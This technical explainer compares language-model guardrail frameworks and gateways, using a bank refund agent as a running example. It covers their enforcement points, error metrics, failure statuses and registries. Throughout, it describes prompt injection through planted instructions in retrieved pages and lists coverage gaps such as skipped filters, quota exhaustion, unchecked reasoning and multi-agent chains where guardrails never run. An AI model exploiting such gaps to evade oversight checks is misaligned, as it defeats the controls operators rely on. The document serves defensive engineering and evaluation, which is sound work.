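# Comparing enforcement points and failure handling in language-model guardrail frameworks

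## What a guardrail does and the terms used to describe it

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that inspects the model's input, output or planned actions and can change what happens next. A guardrail framework is the software that controls when these checks run, passes them content and carries out their results. Companies use guardrails, for instance, to keep a chatbot from leaking personal data or to keep a stranger's text from steering an assistant that can spend money. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), describes a fragmented field in which separate teams build for separate scenarios. The terminology is also inconsistent. "Guardrail" can mean a classifier that returns a label or the whole system that blocks a request, and the two protect an application to very different degrees.

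### A bank's support agent

A language model takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text, a small piece at a time. An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools, which are functions such as a database query or a payment. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt so the model can answer from material that was not in its training. Streaming means showing the user the answer while the model is still producing it.

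Suppose a bank runs a support agent of this kind. A customer writes that the bank took her £12 card fee twice, and asks for one payment back. The agent searches the bank's help pages and retrieves the fee policy. It then calls a refund tool with her account number and the amount, receives a confirmation, and streams a reply. A check could run at any of these moments:

| Moment | What a check could inspect | What it could still prevent |
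| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's message arrives | The message | The model acting on it |
| The search returns a document | The text of the help page | Planted instructions reaching the model |
| The model requests a refund | Tool name, account, amount | The payment |
| The refund tool returns its result | The confirmation and any account data in it | Private data entering the prompt |
| The answer streams out | The text so far | The customer reading the rest |

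Each row is an enforcement point, a place in the flow of a request where a guardrail can still change the outcome. Depending on the product, it is also called a rail, stage, hook or intervention point. Checks can also run inside the model's computation, which Wang and colleagues call "intra-processing". These checks need access to the model's internal states, which a bank renting a closed model over the internet does not have.

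The timing of a check affects what it can prevent. A check on the finished answer may catch a rude sentence, but it runs too late to stop a payment that has already been made. If someone hides an instruction in a help page, an attack known as prompt injection, a check on the customer's message will miss it.

### Training and prompt instructions

Wang and colleagues distinguish guardrails from tuning-based defences, which alter the model itself, and from prompt-based defences. Guardrails do not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

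The bank will probably rely on all of these. The model's developer trained it to refuse help with fraud, and the bank's prompt contains the line "never refund more than £100". Both make a bad refund less likely, but neither is a guardrail, because neither separately checks the model's output. If the model requests a £5,000 refund anyway, the harness runs it. A guardrail at that point would check the amount and block the request, regardless of why the model made it.

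NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework from NVIDIA, includes "self-check" rails, which give a language model a written company policy and a message and ask it whether to block the message, yes or no. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the documentation for the edition in Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.5, allows the model that the rail protects to perform this check itself. This is a borderline case, but it still counts as a guardrail because a separate call produces the answer and the service acts on it. The check is less independent, though, because a message that misleads the model in one call may well mislead it in the other.

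### Detecting, deciding and enforcing

Suppose a streamed reply to a customer contains an account number. Detection is finding the number. Policy determines whether it may stay. In this case, the customer may see her own account number but nobody else's. Enforcement is holding the text back or masking the digits. "Guardrail" covers all of this work, and products divide it differently.

A small example in Red Hat's documentation shows the separate steps of a guardrail clearly. A Python function counts the words in a user's message (detection). It then compares the count with a limit of 100 and returns a label (the decision): too long, long enough for a warning (above 80 words), or allowed. A separate script reads the label and, if the message is too long, sends a fixed reply and stops the request. If the word "stop" were removed from the script, detection and decision would still work, but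 the message would reach the model.

Access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may open what, has long had names for the split between deciding and enforcing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *policy decision point* as a component that computes access decisions by evaluating the policies that apply, and a *policy enforcement point* as the component that enforces those decisions when somebody requests a protected object. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft from the industry standards body OASIS, also makes the enforcement point responsible for requesting each decision, so a decision point provides no protection unless it is consulted.

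Detection corresponds more roughly to the policy information point, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as the source of the telemetry and other information needed for a decision. An access-control system can look up an employee's department in a directory, but a guardrail usually has to estimate whether a message contains a threat or an attack, so its decisions can be wrong even when every component is working.

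Model Armor, Google Cloud's service for screening prompts and responses, can leave enforcement to the application. According to its documentation as of December 2026, Model Armor "functions only as a detector" when an application calls it directly through a REST API, using an ordinary web request that returns structured data. The service returns its findings, and the application's own code has to block or allow each message. If the bank's programmers call the service but forget to act on its findings, every message goes through.

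The alternative is to connect Model Armor to another Google Cloud service that already handles the traffic, such as Agent Gateway, which sits between agents and whatever they communicate with. An administrator can then choose "inspect only" or "inspect and block". With "inspect and block", the integration itself stops the content, and the bank doesn't have to change its application.

The REST route is slightly more than a detector, because its findings already reflect some of the bank's policy. The bank's configuration sets a confidence level for harmful-content categories such as harassment, and the service reports a match only at or above that level. The routes also differ in what they can inspect. The REST API accepts text, documents and images, while the integrations accept only text, except the one for Gemini Enterprise, which also accepts documents. Google Cloud lists the integration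 with its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform as covering non-streaming calls, so the bank's streamed reply would fall outside it. Better filters would not fix this, because the gap is in coverage, the share of relevant content that passes through an enforcement point at all.

The NeMo Guardrails service similarly separates checking a message from acting on the result. In OpenShift AI 3.5, an application can send messages to an endpoint (a web address that accepts requests) named `/v1/guardrail/checks`. The service runs its input rails on user messages, its output rails on the model's messages and its tool-input rails on tool messages, then returns a status without generating an answer. NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails*, which describes the equivalent endpoint in NVIDIA's own platform as of December 2026, recommends using it to screen input before a model call while the application keeps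 control of routing. The application is the enforcement point in access-control terms.

The other endpoint, `/v1/chat/completions`, runs the input rails, calls the model and runs the output rails before returning a response. NVIDIA's *Chat with Guardrailed Model* describes its version as compatible with OpenAI's widely used chat interface, which suggests that a developer could point an existing application at it. Red Hat, however, warns that the endpoint "is not a transparent proxy" and may modify, drop or overwrite parts of the request and the response. For applications that need tool calling, it suggests calling the model and the checks endpoint in separate steps. The bank's agent has a refund tool, so it would probably use separate calls, and its own harness would be responsible for stopping a bad refund.

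### Counting a check's mistakes

A verdict is what a check concludes about a piece of content, such as allowed or not allowed. Since verdicts are often estimates, a comparison needs a way to count the wrong ones. Suppose the bank runs a prompt-injection check on 1,000 customer messages that its staff have already labelled by hand (the counts are invented):

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
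| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message breaks the rule | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Message is permitted | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The 19 permitted messages that the check flagged are false positives. The 10 attacks that it let through are false negatives. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the check catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted messages that it wrongly stops, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. The name is accurate only if the bank blocks whatever the check flags. Under a setting like "inspect only", those 19 customers would notice nothing.

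Even with a false-block rate of only 2%, 19 of the 59 flagged messages, about a third, were permitted messages. This share grows as attacks become rarer. With 5 attacks in 1,000 messages and the same recall and false-block rate, the check would catch 4 attacks and stop about 20 permitted messages, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. A count of blocked requests is easy to take from a log, but it is therefore poor evidence of how well a guardrail works.

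Research papers use other names for the same quantities. Wang and colleagues call the false-block rate the "false positive rate". Their "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks that the guardrail classifies as safe, so it equals one minus recall: 20% for the bank's check. They also report an "attack success rate", which is easy to confuse with it. In their formal definition an attack succeeds only if two conditions hold together:

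$$\text{Assess}(\mathcal{G}_R, X) = \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_R$ is the guardrail, $X$ is the content it inspects (the prompt or the response), $R$ is the model's response, and JUDGE tests whether that response meets the attacker's harmful goal $G$. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the content through and the model complies. If the bank's model refuses 7 of the 10 attacks that pass the check, 3 of the 50 attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 6%. A more cautious model would lower that rate even if the check stayed the same.

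All of these rates depend on someone having decided what the rule forbids. In a sample on NVIDIA's page about the checks endpoint, a user asks how to collect a life insurance policy and the assistant replies "You are stupid." The input check blocks the question and the output check passes the insult. Blocking the question looks like a clear false positive, since nothing in the sample's input policy seems to forbid it. The insult is harder to score because the output policy bans "harmful content" but calls for politeness only in refusals, so two careful labellers could disagree about whether the check should have blocked it.

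### A broken rule and a broken check

The table above does not cover messages that the check failed to examine. A violation is a verdict that the content breaks a rule. In an execution failure, the check produces no valid verdict, whether because of a timeout, a crash, an outage or unreadable input. Two requests to Model Armor, one of each kind, illustrate the difference.

Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* gives an example in which a developer submits an unsafe prompt and receives a response with two summary fields. `filterMatchState` is `MATCH_FOUND` because the prompt matched two filters, one for dangerous content and one for prompt injection and jailbreaks. `invocationResult` is `SUCCESS` because every filter ran.

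Suppose the bank's customer sends her harmless question about the card fee, and the bank keeps its settings for detecting sensitive data in a separate Google Cloud project. Model Armor needs extra permissions to use those settings, and nobody has granted them, so her message isn't checked for sensitive data. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference, a permission problem or a server error may cause a filter's state to be `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, and `invocationResult` becomes `PARTIAL` if some filters did not run, or `FAILURE` if none did. `filterMatchState` has no value in use for "not examined", so a harness that reads only that field could mistake a skipped filter for a clean message.

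The status labels are easy to misread because frameworks define them differently. In Model Armor's summary, `SUCCESS` means that the filters ran, so it can accompany a prompt that the bank should block. In the NeMo checks endpoint, `success` means that the content passed. Red Hat documents three overall statuses for that endpoint, `success`, `blocked` and `error`. NVIDIA's page lists only `success` and `blocked`, so a programmer working from it has no documented status for a check that broke.

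Heavy traffic alone can cause an execution failure. Google Cloud gives each project a default quota of 1,200 Model Armor requests a minute and returns an error for requests beyond it. If the bank called Model Armor at all five moments in its agent's flow, 240 customer questions a minute would use up the quota, and Model Armor would not check the next customer's message, whatever it contained.

This problem arose earlier in access control. OASIS's draft allows four outcomes for a decision: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate, which covers errors in evaluation. Whether a missing attribute counts as an error depends on configuration. If a policy refers to an attribute that is missing from the request, evaluation continues with an empty set of values unless the policy's author has explicitly specified Indeterminate. Guardrail frameworks face a similar choice after an execution failure.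 They can let the request continue (fail-open) or stop it (fail-closed). A violation and an execution failure can also occur together, when one filter matches and another never runs, so a harness needs a rule for each.

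## The range of frameworks, gateways, guard models and registries

The choice between failing open and failing closed belongs to the software that holds the request, and some products sold as guardrails never hold it. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a model that labels text, so it has no request to stop. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, sort the controls for agents into monitoring tools, gateways, content guardrails and access-control systems. Their guardrail group contains both Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, which can block a request, so a finer division is more useful for comparing products:

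| Kind | Examples | What it supplies | What the bank would still need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmable toolkit | NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI, OpenAI Guardrails | Code that runs chosen checks around a model call and acts on the results | Its own rules, and sometimes detectors |
| Security toolkit | LlamaFirewall | Several attack detectors in one package | Code that calls them at the right moments |
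| Guard model | Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard | A label for a piece of text | Everything that acts on the label |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, AISIX, agentgateway | A proxy that can stop traffic | Detectors, and applications that use the proxy |
| Cloud service | Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft Foundry, Model Armor | Hosted detectors, sometimes with blocking | Application code wherever the service only reports |
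| Policy engine | Progent, AgentSpec | Decisions on individual tool calls | Rules for each tool |

### Toolkits

Developers using NeMo Guardrails list the checks they want, called rails, in a configuration file. They can also script parts of a conversation in a dedicated language, Colang. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* distinguishes five types of rail, for user input, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool calls and output.

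The latest version of NeMo Guardrails in early November 2026 was 0.24.1, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. Since version 0.24.0, rails return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform. Previously, the framework could infer the decision from a true-or-false value or a number. Custom rails that rely on the old setting raise an error, so code in older tutorials may no longer run.

Guardrails AI is both a company and its open-source Python framework. A developer creates a `Guard` object, attaches validators that each make one check, and passes text through it. The README for Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai/guardrails* also describes using the framework to get a model to produce structured data, such as a valid JSON record. This probably explains why so many of the validators check format.

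It is less clear how actively the company is developing the framework. beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from an automated tracker, classed it as "stalling" in October, with the last code change on 26 August. That is weak evidence, since a project can go quiet for a month or two after a large release. The evidence is clearer for LLM Guard, another open-source library. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on the blog of the vendor Grepture, reports that the library's repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. The package still installs, but the repository no longer accepts fixes.

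OpenAI's *Guardrails*, as documented in January 2026, replaces the client code that applications use to call OpenAI's models. The developer swaps `AsyncOpenAI` for `GuardrailsAsyncOpenAI` and supplies a configuration file, and the checks then run on every call. Its Python module has the same name as Guardrails AI's, `guardrails`, so the two would probably clash in one project.

Meta's LlamaFirewall has a narrower purpose. Toyoda and colleagues describe it as combining a jailbreak detector, a check that an agent's behaviour still matches its stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code in the agent's output. None of these covers a company rule such as the bank's £100 limit on refunds.

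### Guard models

A guard model is a model trained to classify content. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe one way to get a verdict from such a model. Their model reads the text, and the first token (unit of text) that it produces is either "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each of these tokens a raw score, $u$ for "unsafe" and $s$ for "safe". The probability $p$ that the text is unsafe depends only on the gap between the two scores:

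$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s - u}}$$

With scores of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.27, so the verdict is "safe" if the threshold is 0.5. Wang and Li also supply a platform that acts on the verdict, and they call both the model and the platform OpenGuardrails. The statement "OpenGuardrails blocked the message" can be true only of the platform, because the model doesn't act on its verdicts.

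Other guard models return more detailed verdicts. Llama Guard can list the policies that a prompt violates, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard returns a short text with fields for safety and category. Wang and Li compared their model with Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) and Qwen3Guard in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion. Any framework that uses one of these models has to parse that model's format. For example, NVIDIA's patch release 0.24.1 fixes NeMo's content-safety rails so that they can parse responses from Nemotron 3.5, a newer NVIDIA model.

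### Gateways and cloud services

A gateway is a proxy, so it can block traffic, and one installation can serve every application that sends its calls through it. Toyoda and colleagues describe LiteLLM, AISIX and agentgateway as sharing a modular structure in which policy modules attach to a chain of filters. In agentgateway's *Guardrails*, the modules for model traffic are called prompt guards, which can run on requests, responses or both.

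Cloud services are harder to classify because the label describes who runs the software, not what it does. Model Armor, as described above, can either act solely as a detector or block content through another Google Cloud service. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can serve as a detector for another provider's gateway, such as LiteLLM, which calls it through the ApplyGuardrail interface.

In Foundry, Microsoft defines a guardrail as "a named collection of controls". Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to check for it, and the response. The bank might create a control that detects and blocks planted instructions in its tools' output. Classifiers from another Microsoft product, Azure AI Content Safety, detect the risks. In June 2026, Foundry's guardrails for agents were still in preview and covered only agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service.

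### Policy engines for tool calls

Progent and AgentSpec are research systems that control an agent's actions. An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a predicate (a condition to test) and an enforcement mechanism. For the bank, a call to the refund tool could trigger a rule that checks whether the amount is above £100 and, if it is, blocks the call.

Progent applies symbolic rules to tool names and arguments, and its policy can become stricter during a run but not looser. The same call under the same rules always gets the same decision, which is probably useful in audited settings such as banking. Such rules are much less useful for free text, because no one can list every offensive sentence in advance.

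### Products inside products

Many of these products can run one another. The bank could send its traffic through LiteLLM, which can call a Guardrails AI server. That server can run a validator built on Llama Guard, listed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, as `guardrails-ai-llamaguard-7b`. In this chain, Llama Guard would label each message, Guardrails AI would turn the label into a pass or a fail, and LiteLLM would block the request if the message failed.

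One framework can also call another. NVIDIA's *Third-Party APIs* includes a configuration in which NeMo Guardrails checks a model's output with Guardrails AI's toxic-language validator, which runs a classifier called toxic-bert. A gateway can also call NeMo Guardrails. In TrueFoundry's *NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails Integration*, the gateway calls a small wrapper service that runs NeMo's self-check rails.

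Products that look like competitors can share the same component. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, does the detection in Guardrails AI's "Detect PII" (personally identifiable information) validator. Red Hat uses it in a sample configuration for NeMo Guardrails, LiteLLM offers it as a guardrail, and OpenAI warns that its own toolkit may use it. A buyer who compared how well these four find phone numbers might mostly be measuring differences in Presidio's settings.

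Some of these components also run outside guardrails. Databricks lets developers use Guardrails AI's validators as scorers, which grade a model's outputs during an evaluation. The toxicity classifier is the same in both uses, but as a scorer it only grades the reply.

A single ranking hides these relationships. Wang and Li's feature table lists LlamaFirewall and PromptGuard 2 in separate rows, although they describe PromptGuard 2 as the detector inside LlamaFirewall. The table has a tick for LlamaFirewall's defence against manipulation but a cross for PromptGuard 2's. LlamaFirewall's other components may account for the difference, or the cross may be a mistake. The table also has a column for multilingual support, which makes sense for a model but not for a toolkit such as NeMo Guardrails, whose language coverage depends on the detector in each rail.

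A ranking works better when every entry does the same job. In a 2026 comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis tested safety models, hosted moderation services and, as what it called an exploratory baseline, two general language models prompted to classify text. All of these take text and return a label, so they can be scored on the same metric. NVIDIA's role deserves some caution because it makes guard models itself.

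### Guardrails Hub

A registry is a catalogue of ready-made guardrails. Guardrails AI (2024) launched one of the best known, Guardrails Hub, in February 2024 as a place to find and share validators. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.4.0*, one reason for the Hub was to let developers add specialised checks without making the core package larger.

Developers originally installed a validator with the command `guardrails hub install`, which fetched a manifest (a file describing the package) and ran a script named in it. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a serious flaw in versions up to 0.6.7. The installer did not validate the script's path, so an attacker who could publish to the Hub could run code on the machine of anyone who installed the attacker's package.

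Guardrails AI began retiring that command in version 0.11.0 and moved the validators to PyPI. To check the support agent's replies for insults, the bank's developer would now install `guardrails-ai-toxic-language` with pip, Python's standard installer, and run a separate command to download the classifier. In the application, the developer would import `ToxicLanguage`, attach it to a `Guard` and pass each reply to the guard's `validate` function.

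The company also shut down the servers that ran some validators' models for users. Teams now have to run those models on their own machines or host an endpoint for them. Guardrails AI gives 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the servers and the old registry, while AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile last checked on 28 August, gives 25 August. Both dates have passed, so instructions that rely on the old installer are obsolete.

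On 11 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version (0.10.1) of the main framework, `guardrails-ai`, on PyPI. According to NVD, security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 were unaffected, but anyone who had installed 0.10.1 on a machine needed to replace the passwords and keys accessible from it.

The Hub's website is still useful for browsing. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* listed 65 validators in late November 2026, with filters for use case, risk, content type, language and the kind of computation a validator needs, but none for speed or accuracy. The total is a poor measure of safety because the validators check for very different things. One detects jailbreaks, another passes text only if it is exactly two words long, and a third looks for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric.

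The descriptions are not always reliable either. "Responsiveness Check", filed under factuality, has the same description as the politeness check. Guardrails AI's *Bert Toxic Language Validator* is classed as a "Format" validator, although it checks for toxic language. Its developer field contains only an e-mail address.

### Catalogues from NVIDIA, LiteLLM and Mozilla.ai

NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* covers the rails that come with NeMo Guardrails, which use NVIDIA's own safety models, community models, self-check prompts and outside vendors' services. A developer activates a rail by adding its flow to the configuration file. For many of the outside services, the catalog entry is little more than the name of an API key and a few lines to copy.

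Since version 0.24.0, each built-in rail has also had a manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Manifest Reference*, the manifest declares the rail's configuration, dependencies, actions and privacy behaviour, and keeps discovery separate from execution, so software can read what a rail needs before running any of its code. This is safer than the old Hub installer, which ran a script straight from the manifest.

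LiteLLM's provider list is broader but less detailed. On 5 December 2026 it had 53 entries, each with a one-line description. The entries include vendors' detectors, cloud services, the whole Guardrails AI framework and tools for writing a custom check. Two entries only shorten the model's input and are not safety checks. One compresses tool outputs and documents, and the other blanks out irrelevant tool results. Only four of the descriptions mention failing open. LiteLLM lists both Pangea and CrowdStrike AIDR, whereas NVIDIA has deprecated its Pangea integration and tells users to move to CrowdStrike's.

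The gateway maker WSO2 has a similarly mixed catalogue, which lists a limit on the number of sentences alongside Bedrock Guardrails and IBM's Granite Guardian model.

Mozilla.ai built any-guardrail to make guard models easier to swap. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that testing several is hard because each model tends to need its own way of preparing the text and reading the result. The library handles those steps, so a developer creates a guardrail by name, passes text to `validate` and reads the `valid` field. It began with open-source models, but its catalogue, *Guardrails*, now lists 40 entries and describes eight of them as hosted services.

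However, the guardrails are not fully interchangeable. *Lakera Guard*, the entry for a hosted service, accepts either text or a list of chat messages. The same list would raise an error in WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### What three registry entries disclose

Three entries from different registries show how uneven the information is. Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* entry describes the validator from the bank example, the *WildGuard* entry is an any-guardrail page, and the ActiveFence entry in NVIDIA's catalogue describes a hosted moderation service. The last column covers only this catalogue entry, not the longer page about ActiveFence that NVIDIA links to.

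| Fact | Toxic Language | WildGuard | ActiveFence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | A string, intended to be model output | One user request, with or without the reply | User input or model output |
| Available fix | Removes toxic sentences or the whole text | Not stated | Not stated |
| Underlying model | toxic-bert | `allenai/wildguard` | Not stated |
| Latency | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
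| Test results | A link to experiments, without figures | Scores on six datasets | Not stated |
| Behaviour on error | Not stated | Counts an unreadable verdict as a failed check | Not stated |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Not stated |

None of the three gives a latency, though a bank that streams its replies would want to know how long each check takes. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* defines the metadata for every any-guardrail entry. It has fields for what a guardrail detects, when it runs, the form of its result and how it executes, but none for latency or behaviour on error, so a developer cannot search by either.

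WildGuard's entry is the most informative. Its results include a warning mark beside WildGuardMix, the dataset the model was trained on, and list false-positive rates of 1.2% on one dataset and 79% on another. According to the entry, an unreadable verdict "fails closed", which here means that `valid` becomes false. The application still has to stop the message, and the entry does not cover crashes or timeouts.

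The Toxic Language entry lists the default response to a toxic sentence as `noop`, which leaves the text alone. But Guardrails AI announced in its guide to version 0.6 that it was changing the default from `noop` to `exception`, which raises an error, because new users could not tell whether their validators were working. A developer who trusts the wrong page could let an insult reach a customer while believing that the check would stop it. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the response explicitly, as the entry's usage example does.

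## Where and when checks run around a model call

A validator set to block is useless if it runs at the wrong time, so a guardrail's definition needs to state which content the check reads and what must wait for its result. Depending on the product and its settings, the check may delay the model call, a tool call, the display of output to the customer, or nothing.

### The refund request, point by point

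The customer's complaint about the second £12 fee reaches the input check first. If the model call waits for the result, blocking the message here prevents every later step, including the search and the refund. A masking check can also remove her card number before the text goes to an outside model provider. An input check can't examine the help page or the refund request because they come later.

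Products differ in how much of the conversation they check at this point. The AISIX gateway checks every message in the request by default. Its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior* explains that agent clients resend the whole conversation with each request, so one old message that matches a rule keeps blocking later requests, even harmless ones. The `latest_turn` setting restricts the check to messages after the model's last reply, but AISIX still forwards the older ones to the model. Kong, another gateway, has a plugin that sends only the last chat message to Model Armor by default, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* page says that since version 1.103.0, guardrails on one of its routes also scan the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. A strict attack filter can block a long system prompt even when the user's own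 text is harmless.

Dialogue control comes next, and among these products only NeMo Guardrails has a separate point for it. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, its dialog rails run after the framework has computed a canonical form, a short standard description of what the user wants. The bank could script that any complaint about a charge leads to a question about which card the customer used, before the agent discusses refunds. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* adds that these rails run only if the developer has defined at least one kind of user message. They can keep a conversation on an approved path only if the framework matches the message to the right description. A language model may already have processed the message to produce that description, in which case the rails run too late to keep an attack away from that model.

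The fee policy is the first text in the request that came from neither the customer nor the model. NeMo's retrieval rails can drop or rewrite a passage before it enters the prompt, which is the time to remove a planted instruction. These rails run after the search, so if the query contained an account number and went to an outside search service, they can't prevent that disclosure.

Most other products have no separate point for checking retrieved text, so they have to check it elsewhere. Microsoft's prompt filtering in Azure includes a detector for instructions planted in documents, but it works only if the application marks where each document begins and ends. Retrieved text can also arrive as a tool result, such as when an agent fetches a help page by calling a search tool. NeMo's retrieval rails would probably miss that page because they check text from the framework's own knowledge base.

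The bank's £100 limit belongs at the tool call, where a check can read the tool's name, the account and the amount before the money leaves the bank. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* explains that the Pydantic AI Harness, an add-on to a Python framework for building agents, runs its tool guard after other components have had a chance to change the arguments. If the guard ran earlier, it could approve £12 and another component could then change the amount.

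Some tool-call checks are less thorough than their names suggest. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a rail that blocks calls to undeclared tools and calls whose arguments don't fit the tool's JSON Schema, a formal description of the arguments the tool accepts. A £5,000 refund would pass if the schema required only a number. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* also lists NeMo checks for individual tools, one of which evaluates a fixed expression over the arguments and could enforce the £100 limit.

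The refund tool returns its result after the payment has gone through. A check on a tool result can still keep the account data in the confirmation out of the model's next prompt, or remove an instruction planted in a web page. Requesting another attempt can be risky. In Pydantic's harness, a `retry` verdict on a tool result runs the tool again, so the customer could be refunded twice, for a total of £24. NeMo's standard rail for tool results wouldn't catch a planted instruction because it checks only structure, such as whether each result belongs to an earlier call.

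The output check can keep an insult or someone else's account number from reaching the customer, but it runs too late to stop the refund. Blocking the answer at this stage may even lead to a second refund request, since a customer who receives an error instead of a confirmation could reasonably ask again.

Output checks also tend to skip the reasoning that many models write before their answer. In NeMo Guardrails, the reasoning bypasses the output rails, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. AISIX used to scan it incidentally on some routes but now deliberately excludes it, except in a fallback for traffic whose format the gateway can't interpret. An application that displays the model's reasoning would therefore show customers text that no output check had examined.

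### Where each product places its checks

The table uses the names in vendors' documentation as of early December 2026, except for Foundry's, which date from June. A dash means the product has no separate enforcement point for that content. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has its own guardrails, so it is listed separately from the OpenAI Guardrails library. MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

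| Product | User input | Retrieved text | Tool call | Tool result | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeMo, LLMRails engine | Input rails, then dialog rails | Retrieval rails | Execution rails, for custom actions | Execution rails, for custom actions | Output rails |
| NeMo, IORails engine | Input rails | – | Tool-call rails | Tool-result rails | Output rails |
| OpenAI Guardrails | `preflight` before the model, `input` alongside it | – | Prompt-injection check, with `GuardrailAgent` | Prompt-injection check, with `GuardrailAgent` | `output` |
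| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrails, alongside the model by default | – | Tool input guardrails | Tool output guardrails | Output guardrails |
| Microsoft Foundry | User input | – | Tool call (preview, agents only) | Tool response (preview, agents only) | Output |
| LiteLLM | `pre_call` before the model, `during_call` alongside it | – | `post_call`, on the model's response | `pre_call`, on the next request | `post_call`; `logging_only` afterwards, without blocking |
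| AISIX | `input` | – | `input`, on MCP calls | `output`, on MCP results | `output` |
| TrueFoundry | Hook before the model | – | Hook before an MCP tool | Hook after an MCP tool | Hook after the model, except on streams |
| Pydantic AI Harness | `InputGuardrail` | – | `ToolGuardrail`, on arguments | `ToolGuardrail`, on results | `OutputGuardrail` or `StreamGuardrail` |
| Bedrock Guardrails, in the Converse API | Prompts | – | Not evaluated | Not evaluated | Model responses |
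| Kong with Model Armor | `INPUT` | – | – | – | `OUTPUT` |

Foundry's agent guardrails are in preview as a whole, and Microsoft separately labels the tool-call and tool-response points as previews. The input and output points also work on models, where Microsoft does not label them as previews.

NeMo has two rows because it has two engines. LLMRails runs Colang scripts and supports all five rail types. IORails, which compiles each rail from its manifest, is faster but leaves out dialog, retrieval and execution rails. NVIDIA's matrix shows that IORails runs 33 of the 34 built-in input flows, 29 of the 36 output flows and none of the 11 retrieval flows. Six of the seven missing output flows need the retrieved passages, mostly to check an answer against them.

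Screening the bank's help pages with a retrieval rail requires LLMRails, but checks on an individual tool's arguments run only on IORails. The framework raises an error at startup if one configuration includes both. The bank would have to configure the two checks separately or screen the help pages another way.

NVIDIA warns that a misspelled rail name makes the framework fall back to LLMRails, which runs none of the structural tool rails, and that only a log warning records this. A developer can prevent the fallback by setting `require_iorails=True`.

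NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about which engines validate tool calls. *Engine Feature Support* says both LLMRails and IORails do, whereas *Tool Calling* and *Rail Engine Support* say only IORails does. IORails has changed quickly, so advice written for version 0.21.0 is a poor guide to the current version. In 0.21.0, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, it ran only a few of NVIDIA's own safety checks and could not stream.

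A gateway that carries only model traffic can still inspect tool use indirectly. The model's request for a refund is part of its response, so a `post_call` check in LiteLLM can read it before the harness runs the tool. The refund tool's confirmation arrives in the next request to the model, where a `pre_call` check can read it. In Amazon's Converse interface, however, a guardrail attached to the call evaluates neither the arguments the model generates for a tool nor the results the application returns, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

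### One name for different moments

NeMo's input rails normally run before the model call. In OpenAI Guardrails, the stage before the call is `preflight`, and the *Quickstart* describes the `input` stage as running in parallel with the call. A developer who moved card-number masking from NeMo's input rails to OpenAI's `input` stage because the names matched would probably send the unmasked number to the model.

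Frameworks can use the same name for opposite tool checks. In the Agents SDK, a tool input guardrail checks what goes into the tool before it runs. In *Tool Calling*, NVIDIA names the stages from the model's side, so `tool_output` means the call the model sends and `tool_input` means the result it gets back. A "tool input" check on the refund tool could therefore stop the payment in the Agents SDK, but would run after the payment in NVIDIA's framework. The newer *Rail Engine Support* uses `tool_call` and `tool_result`, which are much harder to misread.

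"Output" is also ambiguous. In Foundry, it means the final answer to the user. AISIX's `output` hook covers model responses, but on an MCP route it covers the tool's result.

When several agents share a conversation, some of their guardrails may never run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the bank splits its assistant into a reception agent, which reads the complaint, and a refund agent, which takes over the conversation, makes the payment and writes the reply. An input guardrail on the refund agent would not run, and neither would an output guardrail on the reception agent. If a third agent worked between them, neither its input guardrails nor its output guardrails would run.

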